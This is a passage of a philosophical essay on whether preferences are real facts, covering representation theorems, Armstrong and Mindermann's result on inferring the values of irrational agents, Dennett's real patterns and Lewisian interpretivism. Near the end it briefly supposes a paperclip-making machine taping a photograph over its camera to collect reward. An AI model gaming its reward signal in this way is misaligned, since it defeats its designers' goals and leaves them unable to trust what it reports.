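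*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a more recent draft by Elliott, offers a better test, based on an analogy with length. On a scale that assigns a rod of m metres the number 10 to the power m, a two-metre rod gets 100 and a three-metre rod gets 1,000. Laid end to end, they get 100,000, so lengths on this scale multiply instead of adding, although the rods are the same. Elliott proposes that two models of an agent likewise describe the same psychology if one fixed rule converts the beliefs in the first model into those in the second, another fixed rule converts the utilities, and all the preferences stay the same.

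Zynda's model passes this test, since 9p + 1 replaces p everywhere. So does the geometric model, because e to the power u replaces u whatever the probabilities are. Choosing between the geometric model and the ordinary one is therefore like choosing between two scales of length. Anna's choices among lotteries show that she is indifferent when the chance of tea is 60 per cent, but not whether tea improves on coffee by more than coffee improves on nothing. The state-dependent model fails the test, because a utility of 0.6 becomes 0.375 in the rain and 1.5 in the dry, and no single rule for utilities produces both, so it is a different account of Anna's mind. Elliott draws a similar conclusion about models in which an agent's attitude to risk exactly cancels out a distortion in her beliefs.

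A realist can use Elliott's test to identify which differences between models matter, but the test cannot establish which of two genuinely different models is true. If both fit all of an agent's choices, observing more choices will not settle the question.

### Can the theorems define states of mind?

Many philosophers have hoped to make belief and desire respectable notions by defining degrees of belief and utilities as whatever numbers a representation theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this cannot work, because a thing can be represented as something it isn't. A bank machine, for example, can be represented as a tireless human teller.

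Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem would keep assigning him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Such a Holmes would be impossible if beliefs and desires were necessarily tied to preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that this tie is an extra assumption and not part of the theorem.

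They then examine the assumptions that might close the gap:

- The numbers describe the beliefs and desires of actual people. This conflicts with the evidence that people often fail to maximise expected utility.
- The numbers are approximately right. Other theories at the same level of abstraction approximate people's behaviour better, and a rough fit gives up the precision that made the theorems attractive.
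- The numbers *would* be right for anyone who obeyed the axioms. Psychologists have no evidence about such people, who might have reached their orderly preferences by some quite different process.
- "Degree of belief" and "utility" simply mean the numbers in the theorem. Then people who break the axioms have neither, and those who obey them maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so is pointless.

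Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek had attacked the definition of belief in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but still has opinions about how likely things are. We can't infer those opinions from his preferences, because any probabilities are consistent with total indifference. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief is a basic notion that nobody should try to define through preference. Unlike Holmes, who is a problem for definitions of both belief and utility, the monk is a problem more for definitions of belief, because it is natural to say that someone who ranks nothing above anything else values everything equally.

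### Reasons to believe the standard model

Defenders of expected utility can accept most of this and still think that the standard model is probably true of many agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that an agent's preferences might be disconnected from her beliefs and desires, but suggest that orderly preferences are usually best explained by the expected utility model having uncovered the beliefs and desires behind them. Simplicity is part of the case, since the ordinary model of Anna's vouchers needs one utility for each drink and its rival needs two. This is a modest reason, and in the umbrella example simplicity would favour the wrong model.

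A stronger reason is that beliefs and desires explain more than just choices. If Anna knows that it has rained on half of all days like this one, a probability of 0.5 fits her evidence, while 0.8 would need explaining. How surprised she is when it rains is also relevant. Such evidence can favour one of two models that predict the same choices, but it comes from psychology, not from the theorem. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise wants to start with degrees of belief that aim at the truth and work from there towards what an agent should prefer.

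The philosopher David Lewis gave a different reason for connecting the numbers with the mind. In his 1974 paper on radical interpretation (working out someone's beliefs and desires from the physical facts), he called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". People already expect one another to do what they think will get them what they want, and to take bigger risks for things they want more. Decision theory makes these expectations systematic. If Lewis is right, the p and the u in the formula resemble belief and desire because the formula summarises what people ordinarily mean by those words.

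Meacham and Weisberg could reply that common sense also includes weakness of will. Everyone knows people who act against what they most want, and explains this by impulse or habit. Elliott (2021) answers on Lewis's behalf that the theory describes how beliefs and desires *typically* work, so it can be somewhat idealised and individuals can depart from it. This seems right, but it reduces the theorem's role, because the connection between utility and desire now comes from common-sense psychology. Meacham and Weisberg themselves favour starting from common-sense notions and leaving the details to empirical research.

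### What the theorems offer for people who break the axioms

Psychologists have found in many experiments that people violate independence and transitivity. Meacham and Weisberg also point out that many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. The saving is $10 in both cases, so if only the money and the drive matter to them, they should make both trips or neither.

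A theorist can keep the model by assuming that shoppers enjoy a 20 per cent discount for its own sake, and some of them may. But if the theorist adds such an assumption after every anomaly, utility becomes, in Meacham and Weisberg's phrase, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

The theorems are more useful as a guide to measurement. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, the philosopher Richard Bradley separates measuring belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational people believe and desire. Ramsey assumed that people act on their beliefs and desires, and did not try to prove it. He treated this assumption as a psychological theory that was false in general but close to the truth in the cases that interested him, and then showed how to measure the strength of people's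 beliefs and desires. In the same way, if Anna's choices among drinks are orderly and there is independent reason to think she is weighing how much she wants each one, her indifference at 60 per cent measures the relative strength of those desires. Disorderly choices about insurance would not invalidate that measurement, but they would be a reason not to extend the scale to insurance.

The theorems offer less guidance on how to choose than they seem to. Meacham and Weisberg describe Jones, who prefers to pour a glass of malt whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. His preferences may still obey every axiom, since a consistent puritan could have the same ones. Someone who thinks Jones is irrational must therefore appeal to a principle about acting on one's desires, which the axioms do not contain.

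Economists and psychologists have also developed models that allow for common violations of expected utility theory. Cumulative prospect theory, for example, lets people give extra weight to some probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Some of these models have representation theorems of their own, but fitting a person's choices still doesn't show that a model describes her mind. Unlike the geometric model of Anna, however, they predict different choices from expected utility theory, so experimenters can test them against it.

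## Preferences as a model with no further fact behind it

Expected utility theory assumes that Anna picks the option she ranks highest. People often fail to do what they most want, and an observer who allows for this must work out both what Anna wants and how well she pursues it. AI researchers met this problem when they tried to design machines that learn what people want by watching them. Some concluded that no fact about a person determines what she prefers.

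### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in three parts:

- A policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents her preferences.
- A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all of her rationality and all of her biases.

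A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and those rewards would do exactly what that person does.

Suppose Anna is on a diet, and there is often cake in the office. She always refuses it when she is rested and always eats it when she is tired. This is her whole policy for cake, and her colleague knows it, so he will learn nothing more by watching her. Most people would say that Anna wants to keep to her diet but gives in when she is tired. The table shows this attribution and four others, with the rewards each assigns to refusing and eating.

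| Attribution | Rested: refuse / eat | Tired: refuse / eat | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed dieter | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the best action when rested, and cake when tired |
| Reversed dieter | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the worst action when rested, and cake when tired |
| Always rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Always takes the best action |
| Always self-defeating | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Always takes the worst action |
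| No preferences | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Refuses when rested and eats when tired, whatever the rewards |

All five give the same policy. The reversed dieter wants to break her diet, but when she is rested she does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann construct such a pair by defining −p as the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), so (−p, −R) always produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

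The planner in the last row ignores the rewards, so the zeros could be any other numbers. Anna could want anything, and the planner would still have her refuse cake when rested and eat it when tired. This is the whole proof of the paper's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. So we can't infer anything about what Anna wants from her behaviour without an assumption about how rational she is.

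### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. By this measure, the reversed dieter is almost exactly as simple as the weak-willed one, because adding two minus signs to a program for either turns it into a program for the other.

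The pairs in the last three rows of the table are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying any compatible pair's planner to its rewards yields Anna's policy in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each of these three pairs from the policy, so they can't be much more complex than it is. For the always rational Anna, for example, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. This result holds in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. It can fail in other languages, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is the single character "0".

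Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An account that adopts one set of judgments seems to contain information that the behaviour does not.

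The conjecture is less secure than the theorem. A sensible account of Anna would be complicated, but so is her behaviour. If her brain really has one part that ranks outcomes and another that acts on the ranking, describing those parts might be the shortest way to describe what she does. The extra information need not make the description longer, because a short program can generate a great deal of information. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish the weak-willed dieter from the reversed one.

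Physicists also face rival theories of this kind, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines tiny invisible angels that push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. He replies that a physicist can use either theory because both make the same predictions, whereas the choice between two accounts of someone's preferences matters to anyone who wants to satisfy them. A colleague who wants to help Anna should hide the cake if she is a weak-willed dieter and bring her a slice if she is a reversed one.

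This explains why the choice is important, but not why it has no correct answer. If two theories of gravity made the same predictions and a lot depended on which was true, most people would still think that at most one was true.

### Armstrong's stance

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, he writes that "Humans have no values… nor do any agent" unless an observer makes strong assumptions about their rationality. He describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and the switch is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. Armstrong has given the agent's complete algorithm, so no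 further discovery could decide between these descriptions.

The example is convincing about the button-presser. But an agent that simple may just have no preferences, and it doesn't follow that the same is true of people, who have much more going on inside them.

One reader objected that everyday behaviour rules out the strange attributions. He had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, yet a reversed account implies that he wanted to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but thought that a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that someone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would be writing it by hand. The example also counts against the reversed account only if we assume something about preferences, namely that people generally don't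 want to stab themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong writes that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but a stance, an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose. He borrows the word from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett's purpose is to predict what people will do, while Armstrong's is to find out what they want in order to give it to them.

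Armstrong uses evolution to explain why people agree about one another's preferences. Humans have inherited similar "empathy machinery" for modelling one another, so they tend to find the same preferences in the same person, and those preferences seem to be part of the world. The same machinery once led people to attribute lightning to an angry Thor. Thor is easier to imagine than electromagnetism, although a full description of an angry god would be far more complicated than the physics. An artificial intelligence without this machinery might predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are always rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

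Explaining why people agree does not show that there is nothing for them to be right about. People agree about which things are further away because they share the machinery of depth perception, and some things really are further away than others. People came to doubt that Thor existed because a better explanation of lightning left him out. Armstrong's explanation of why empathy works does not leave preferences out, because it says that people's "internal goals" evolved together with their ability to predict one another. He could reply that these goals are only states of the brain, and that calling them preferences is already taking the stance. But someone who thinks that preferences *are* states of the brain would see no disagreement there.

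The theorem is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it does not rule out that kind of realism. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives a case in which looking inside the agent would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

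In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. But suppose Alice is running one of two programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half, and the other estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the program can tell what she wants, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what its states represent. This problem is hard, but it is different from the one the theorem raises, and accounts of preference as an inner state with a particular causal role are attempts to solve it.

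### Is the number line the only thing that is arbitrary?

Armstrong wrote his 2019 post in answer to a pseudonymous reader, Veedrac, who replied in the comments. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is factually wrong. On this view, the arbitrary part is the function that assigns numbers to outcomes. Veedrac compares it to a temperature scale, which can give hotter things higher or lower numbers. (Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100.) Neither direction is simpler, but it is still a fact that boiling water is hotter than freezing water.

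The same is true of a chess program. One version picks the move with the highest score, and another negates every score and picks the move with the lowest. If the second version runs on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, the same wires carry the same signals in both. Whether the program is trying to win, or trying to lose and failing, then depends only on how someone describes it.

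This is a good answer to the reversed dieter. It also agrees with Elliott's test for when two models of an agent differ only in notation, since one fixed rule converts the rewards, another converts the planner, and the behaviour stays the same. If Anna's planner generally aims for low numbers, then that model uses low numbers to record what she wants. But Veedrac's answer does not cover the always rational Anna. The weak-willed dieter gets a reward of 1 for refusing cake whether she is rested or tired, while the rational Anna gets 1 when rested and 0 when tired. No fixed rule for rewards can turn the same number into two different ones, so the two models differ on what Anna wants when she is tired.

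Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people. He said this does not bother him, because people have preferences "in a subjective sense" and can define them to some extent through empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then asked about an observer who understood everything about conscious experience. If liking something is an emotional state, such an observer would know what people like.

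That is true, but liking is not the same as preferring. The observer could know exactly how much a tired Anna enjoys her cake and how much she regrets it the next day, and still have to decide which of these feelings counts towards what she prefers. A life of pure agony is an easier case, because a person's feelings, choices and considered opinions about it nearly always match.

### Steiner on how people want to be modelled

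Charlie Steiner, another writer on artificial intelligence, comes to a similar view by way of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone tries to maximise it. Trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool taught them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The law is easy to apply here because the trainers obviously wanted a clean pool. It is tempting to assume that everyone likewise has a complete set of "True Values", which a machine could aim at and miss. Steiner denies this in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last part of a series called *Reducing Goodhart*. (By "values" he means roughly what someone wants overall, so his claim applies to preferences.)

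Steiner argues that people are physical systems, and that inferring preferences from a physical system requires choosing a model of it. In an earlier post, *The AI is the model*, he uses his own wish to go to the gym as an example. A complete list of his atoms would not mention the gym. To find the wish, an observer needs a more abstract description that includes a person and a gym, and Steiner thinks that no level of abstraction is the one true level. If several models fit his brain equally well, he regards them all as acceptable, rather than thinking that one is true and observers are unsure which.

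Having to choose a model makes preferences hard to infer, but it doesn't show that there are none to infer. An observer would have to make the same choices even if one set of preferences described Steiner far better than all the others. Steiner's conclusion requires cases in which two models do equally well even given all the facts. The tired Anna may be such a case, and so may a reluctant addict, whom one observer describes as wanting the drug and another as wanting to be rid of it. But almost any sensible model of the dolphin trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool. A realist could say that preferences are like baldness, in that many cases are clear and some have no definite answer.

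Steiner advises an interpreter who has to choose between models to find out how people themselves want to be modelled. Anna might say that her colleague should treat the cake as a lapse and the diet as what she really wants. This preference about how others should interpret her preferences is a meta-preference. Steiner acknowledges that his advice is "self-referential", because an interpreter can discover a meta-preference only by interpreting what Anna says and does, but he thinks this is acceptable.

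The circle is a problem because bad interpretations can also pass the test. Suppose the colleague thinks that Anna always asks for the opposite of what she wants. When she asks him to treat the diet as her real preference, he will conclude that she wants him to treat the cake as her real preference, which he already does. His interpretation is absurd, but it implies that she wants him to interpret her in exactly this way. Requiring consistency with her meta-preferences will therefore lead him to a sensible interpretation only if he starts with a fairly sensible one.

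This may be good enough as practical advice. Most people start with a sensible interpretation of their colleagues, and asking Anna how she sees her own lapses is a reasonable way to improve on it. Steiner says we need no deep justification for wanting a machine to reason about people in a particular way. But if no preference is a fact, then Anna's wish to be understood in a certain way is not a fact either, and it cannot make one interpretation of her correct. Someone who started from different assumptions would be doing something that Steiner and most other people dislike, but would not be mistaken about Anna.

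### Values as a character in a story

The people in these examples seem to learn things about themselves. Anna might take up running because she thinks she wants to, then find after a month that she never wanted to. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, ask what she could have discovered if her beliefs about her values don't describe any object in the world.

Their puzzle comes from David Hume, who argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of the same gap between facts and values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people bridge it by treating reward signals in the brain as evidence of what they value. A pleasant first taste of some food is a fact, and it makes a person more confident that she values that food, much as a wet pavement makes her more confident that it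 has rained. Her values are what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that people can't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe.

Wentworth and Lorell explain what sort of thing values are by imagining a television that shows a strange object called a squirgle. A computer generated the pictures, so the squirgle exists nowhere else. A viewer can still notice a scratch she had missed and predict that it will reappear when the squirgle turns round again, because the pictures are consistent enough for her to summarise them as views of a single object. Readers can likewise learn about Harry Potter, although he exists only in books and films. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, someone's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation summarises her reward signals in this way. They say that this is an empirical claim, and that if reward signals did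 not fit such a summary, anyone who doubted that people have values would be right.

The comparison lets them distinguish three things that could happen to Anna:

- Her values change. If her reward signals are consistently different after she has a child, the best summary is that she valued one thing before and another thing afterwards, as if a second squirgle had replaced the first.
- Her beliefs about her values change. Someone who thinks he values power may find that he hates treading on others to get it. If he would always have felt this way, his values are the same as before and he has noticed something new about them.
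- Her evidence is faulty. When half of the screen turns blue, a viewer assumes that the television has broken. Someone who feels a rush from a drug can similarly conclude that the drug has interfered with her reward signals, and not that she has acquired a new value.

This is a plausible account of how people learn what they value, but it does not quite take them from facts to what ought to be. Saying that Anna values running describes her but does not settle whether she should value it. The account also assumes that a strong positive signal is evidence *for* valuing something, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. The assumption is very natural, but the signals alone do not establish it.

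The drug example shows how much can depend on such assumptions. One commenter pointed out that some people who take a drug say they love it, and don't say it has interfered with anything. Two people with the same signals could disagree about this, and both could summarise the signals consistently. Anna's pleasure in cake when she is tired could likewise be evidence of what she values or a kind of interference. If the object were real, someone could look at it to see whether the television was at fault, but there is no squirgle to look at.

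Another commenter distinguished three ways in which an idea can match the world:

- It may correspond to something physical.
- It may correspond to something in another domain, such as mathematics or the world of the Harry Potter books.
- It may only help someone to predict her experiences better than chance.

According to this commenter, Wentworth and Lorell's argument supports only the last of these, although the comparison with Harry Potter suggests the second and the word "real" in their title suggests the first. The reply was that useful quantities are often like this. In a simple statistical model of a gas, the temperature determines the distribution of particle speeds. Someone who knew the speed of every particle could estimate the temperature very precisely but would still be slightly uncertain, and she would have nothing else in the gas to measure.

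If values have the same status as temperature, that is hardly a reason to doubt that they are real. But a gas has so many particles that the remaining uncertainty about its temperature is tiny. Nobody has shown that reward signals determine a person's values nearly as closely, and disagreements about drugs and cake suggest that they sometimes do not.

Another commenter imagines someone who loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore something like the old signals, using her values to decide which, so her values seem not to depend only on the signals. The reply compares the brain to a messaging service that keeps its messages in a main database and a temporary copy in a cache. If the database is wiped, engineers can restore it from the cache, but in normal operation the database is still the authoritative copy.

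On this reply, the brain does store estimates of value separately from the signals, and those estimates could guide someone's choices without the signals. A realist might say that the stored estimates are her preferences and that the signals are only how she acquired them. Even without that suggestion, Wentworth and Lorell are closer to realism than Armstrong is, because they think that whether a person's reward signals have a consistent summary depends on her brain and not on anyone's purposes.

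### Fictionalism about the mind

Some philosophers hold a similar view of mental states in general, called mental fictionalism. Srivastava (2025), reviewing Adam Toon's *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), describes its thesis as the claim that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires is more like storytelling than a literal description of what is inside people's heads. A fictionalist can still say that Anna wants to keep to her diet even if neuroscientists find nothing in her brain that matches the words.

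Critics say that the view undermines itself, an objection known as "cognitive collapse". The view holds that people only pretend that there are beliefs and desires, but pretending itself seems to be a mental state. Toon argues in *Fictionalism and intentionality* that a fictionalist can avoid the collapse. He claims that the mind *as an inner world of representations* is a useful fiction, so pretence can still be understood as something people do in public with words and gestures. Steiner's appeal to meta-preferences has a similar difficulty, because he relies on what people want to explain how to interpret what they want. He would find it harder to give a similar answer, since a wish to be understood in a certain way is itself a preference.

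Fictions can also have standards of correctness. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, children playing in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. A child who shouts that there is a bear behind the bush is right, within the game, if there is a stump there, even if nobody has seen it yet. If talk about preferences is a game of this kind, Anna's behaviour and brain state take the place of the stumps, and her colleague can be wrong about what she prefers even though he is only playing. But he cannot determine from her behaviour or brain state whether to play by rules that count the cake as a lapse or as what she wants.

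## Preferences as what the best interpretation of an agent says

Interpretivists agree with Armstrong that attributing a preference means interpreting someone, but they think the attribution is true if it belongs to the best overall interpretation of that person. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, traces the idea through Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis, and describes it as assigning a person the mental states that best rationalise her actions, given certain constraints and principles of rationality. So Anna's colleague can be wrong about her if another interpretation is better than his. But the view supports realism only if something other than his purposes makes an interpretation the best.

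### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

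Dennett illustrates the difference with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns off or stays off. An observer who applies this rule cell by cell will never make a mistake. The observer may also notice gliders, which are groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and eaters, which destroy gliders in four steps. Predicting from these patterns is much quicker but riskier, because stray debris can break them.

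In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of gliders and eaters in the Game of Life. It would need trillions of cells, but an observer who knew what it was could predict a great deal about them by looking for a good chess move. The grid contains only visible cells that follow the rule, so no hidden ingredient could be the computer's preference for winning. Still, an observer who never thought of chess would miss a real pattern in the grid.

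### When a pattern is real

Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real comes from information theory. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Suppose Anna's colleague records whether she takes tea or coffee on 1,000 mornings. A complete list takes 1,000 bits, one for each morning. Suppose he can also state in 20 bits that she prefers tea, and this attribution is right on 900 mornings. To recover the full record, he must add the 100 exceptions. If a fraction q of the choices are exceptions, an efficient code for them needs about −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per choice. For q = 0.1 this is 0.469, so the exceptions take 469 bits and the whole description takes about 489.

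A second observer attributes more complicated preferences to Anna, such as preferring coffee before long meetings and after bad nights. His description takes 203 bits but is right on 950 mornings. Listing the exceptions takes about 286 bits, so the total is again 489. Both observers' totals are less than half the length of the full list, so both patterns are real. Yet the observers disagree about at least 50 mornings. When Anna takes coffee before a long meeting, the first observer treats her choice as noise, while the second thinks she preferred coffee.

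Dennett makes the same point with two gamblers, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. If both set their odds sensibly, both get rich. If someone calls Jones's pattern an illusion, he can reply that betting on an illusion would have ruined him.

Dennett then imagines that Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but their disagreements can be serious. Brown might predict that she will kill herself when Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, Jones can count this as one of the errors he expected to make, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in what a person does, and no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs.

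Davidson also thought that several interpretations of a person could be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ, since Jones and Brown make different predictions.

A realist could reply that a tie between two descriptions may only mean that neither observer has found all the order in the record. If Anna's two observers never make a mistake on the same morning, they agree on 850 mornings and are right about all of them. Someone who used both attributions would then need 223 bits to state them and about 138 more to record who was right on the other 150 mornings. That total of about 361 bits is well below 489, so the record contained more order than either observer had found. But if the second observer's 50 mistakes are all among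 the first observer's 100, combining the attributions takes about 506 bits and gains nothing. Dennett's claim concerns cases in which neither interpreter can learn anything from the other's successes. He needs such cases only to be possible, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think they aren't.

### Charity and rationality

A good interpretation must do more than describe behaviour concisely. "Refuses cake when rested, eats it when tired" is a short description of Anna's behaviour, but it doesn't mention preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that equally simple attributions can contradict each other about what she wants. Interpretivists therefore need principles about what people are like.

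Donald Davidson approached the problem through language. He imagined a radical interpreter, who has to understand a speaker without already knowing anything about her language. According to Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about her beliefs and intentions. He can start only from the sentences she accepts as true and the circumstances in which she accepts them. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, this seems to trap him in a circle, because he needs to know what she believes to find out what her sentences mean, and vice versa.

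Davidson broke the circle by holding belief constant. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. So if she accepts a sentence only when it is raining, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Choices present the same difficulty as sentences, because each depends on both a belief and a desire. Davidson took decision theory as a model for working out two unknowns together.

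Lewis (1974) gave his interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, as well as Karl's history and what depends causally on what. Elliott emphasises in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the interpreter has no direct access to facts about Karl's mental life or the meanings of his words. Nobody could carry out this task, but Lewis uses it to ask how the physical facts determine the mental ones.

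Two of Lewis's principles matter most for preferences. The rationalisation principle is that an interpreter should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that make sense of his behaviour as rational action. The principle of charity is that these should be roughly the beliefs and desires we would have if we had lived his life. Charity therefore limits which preferences an interpreter can attribute to Karl even when his behaviour does not.

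These principles eliminate some rival accounts of Anna and the cake. The always self-defeating Anna never does what she wants, and the reversed dieter acts against her desires whenever she is rested. An Anna with no preferences has no reason for doing anything. The principles are less helpful in choosing between the weak-willed dieter and the always rational Anna, who wants to refuse cake when she is rested and to eat it when she is tired. The rationalisation principle favours the always rational Anna, because she never acts against her desires.

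An interpretivist might appeal to more of Anna's behaviour. Perhaps she asks her colleague in the morning to lock the cake away, and apologises the next day for eating it. That fits a weak-willed dieter well, but also someone whose desires change during the day and who tries, while rested, to control what she will do later. The principle of charity might favour the interpretation with steadier desires, since people seldom abandon a goal just because they are tired. Even so, the principles are much better at excluding bizarre interpretations than at settling the disagreements people actually have about one another.

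### Williams's appeal to reasons

Williams (2021) summarises a recent, layered version of Lewis's theory in *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms up. The shape of the strip represents the temperature because the strip has the function of responding to it. Williams thinks that perceptions represent the world in roughly this way, and that intentions have the function of producing particular movements. Beliefs and desires are the states between perceptions and intentions. Their correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act.

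In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of the book that Williams summarises, Pautz explains why consistency is not enough. Somebody throws a rock at Sally, and she moves out of its way. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and does not want it to hit her. A perverse one is that she believes it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that moving will magically make it turn round. Her action makes sense on either interpretation. But on the perverse one, she ignores her reason to believe the rock is coming, which is that she can see it coming, and her reason to want to avoid pain.

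Williams calls this kind of responsiveness to reasons substantive rationality, and contrasts it with structural rationality, which is a matter of consistency. On his theory, an agent can still have irrational beliefs and desires, because the correct interpretation minimizes irrationality without eliminating it.

Williams and Armstrong both think that an interpreter needs normative assumptions as well as facts about behaviour. Armstrong thinks observers supply these assumptions, whereas Williams holds that there are facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, and that these facts help determine what Sally wants. Williams does not try to reduce the normative facts to physical ones. Anyone who doubts that such facts exist will think that preferences still depend on observers' assumptions, as Armstrong claims.

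Pautz notes that Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs, and suggests that feelings could provide reasons for desires. Pain might simply give Sally a reason to want it to stop. That would work for rocks but not for most preferences between drinks, because preferring tea to coffee is no more reasonable than the reverse unless one already likes tea more. If Anna gets equal pleasure from both, the interpreter cannot use reasons to determine which she prefers and has to rely on what she is disposed to choose. He also cannot always appeal to reasons that come from her preferences, since he would need to know the preferences first.

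### Reading values from structure

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses similar ideas to ask what a machine values, given its physical or computational structure. One of his examples is a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. Perhaps the frog mistook the ball for a fly, or perhaps its brain represented only a small dark moving thing, in which case it made no mistake. Petersen is sympathetic to Dennett's view that there may be no fact about which description is right. If the frog also needed to detect warmth before it snapped, "small dark moving thing" would no longer explain its behaviour. Each extra sense, and each way of learning from failure, leaves fewer plausible accounts of what the frog is after.

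Petersen makes a similar point about machines that make paperclips. An ordinary machine bends whatever wire someone feeds it, and few people would say that it wants to make paperclips. That description becomes more natural if the machine looks for wire, protects its power supply and tries new designs. But if its only reward comes from a camera image of paperclips, a clever machine could get the reward by taping a photograph of them over the lens. If it were also rewarded for the feel of wire and the sound of falling clips, then "it wants paperclips" would be a better interpretation. Petersen proposes building machines with many simple rewards of this kind, in the hope that they blend into one complex goal.

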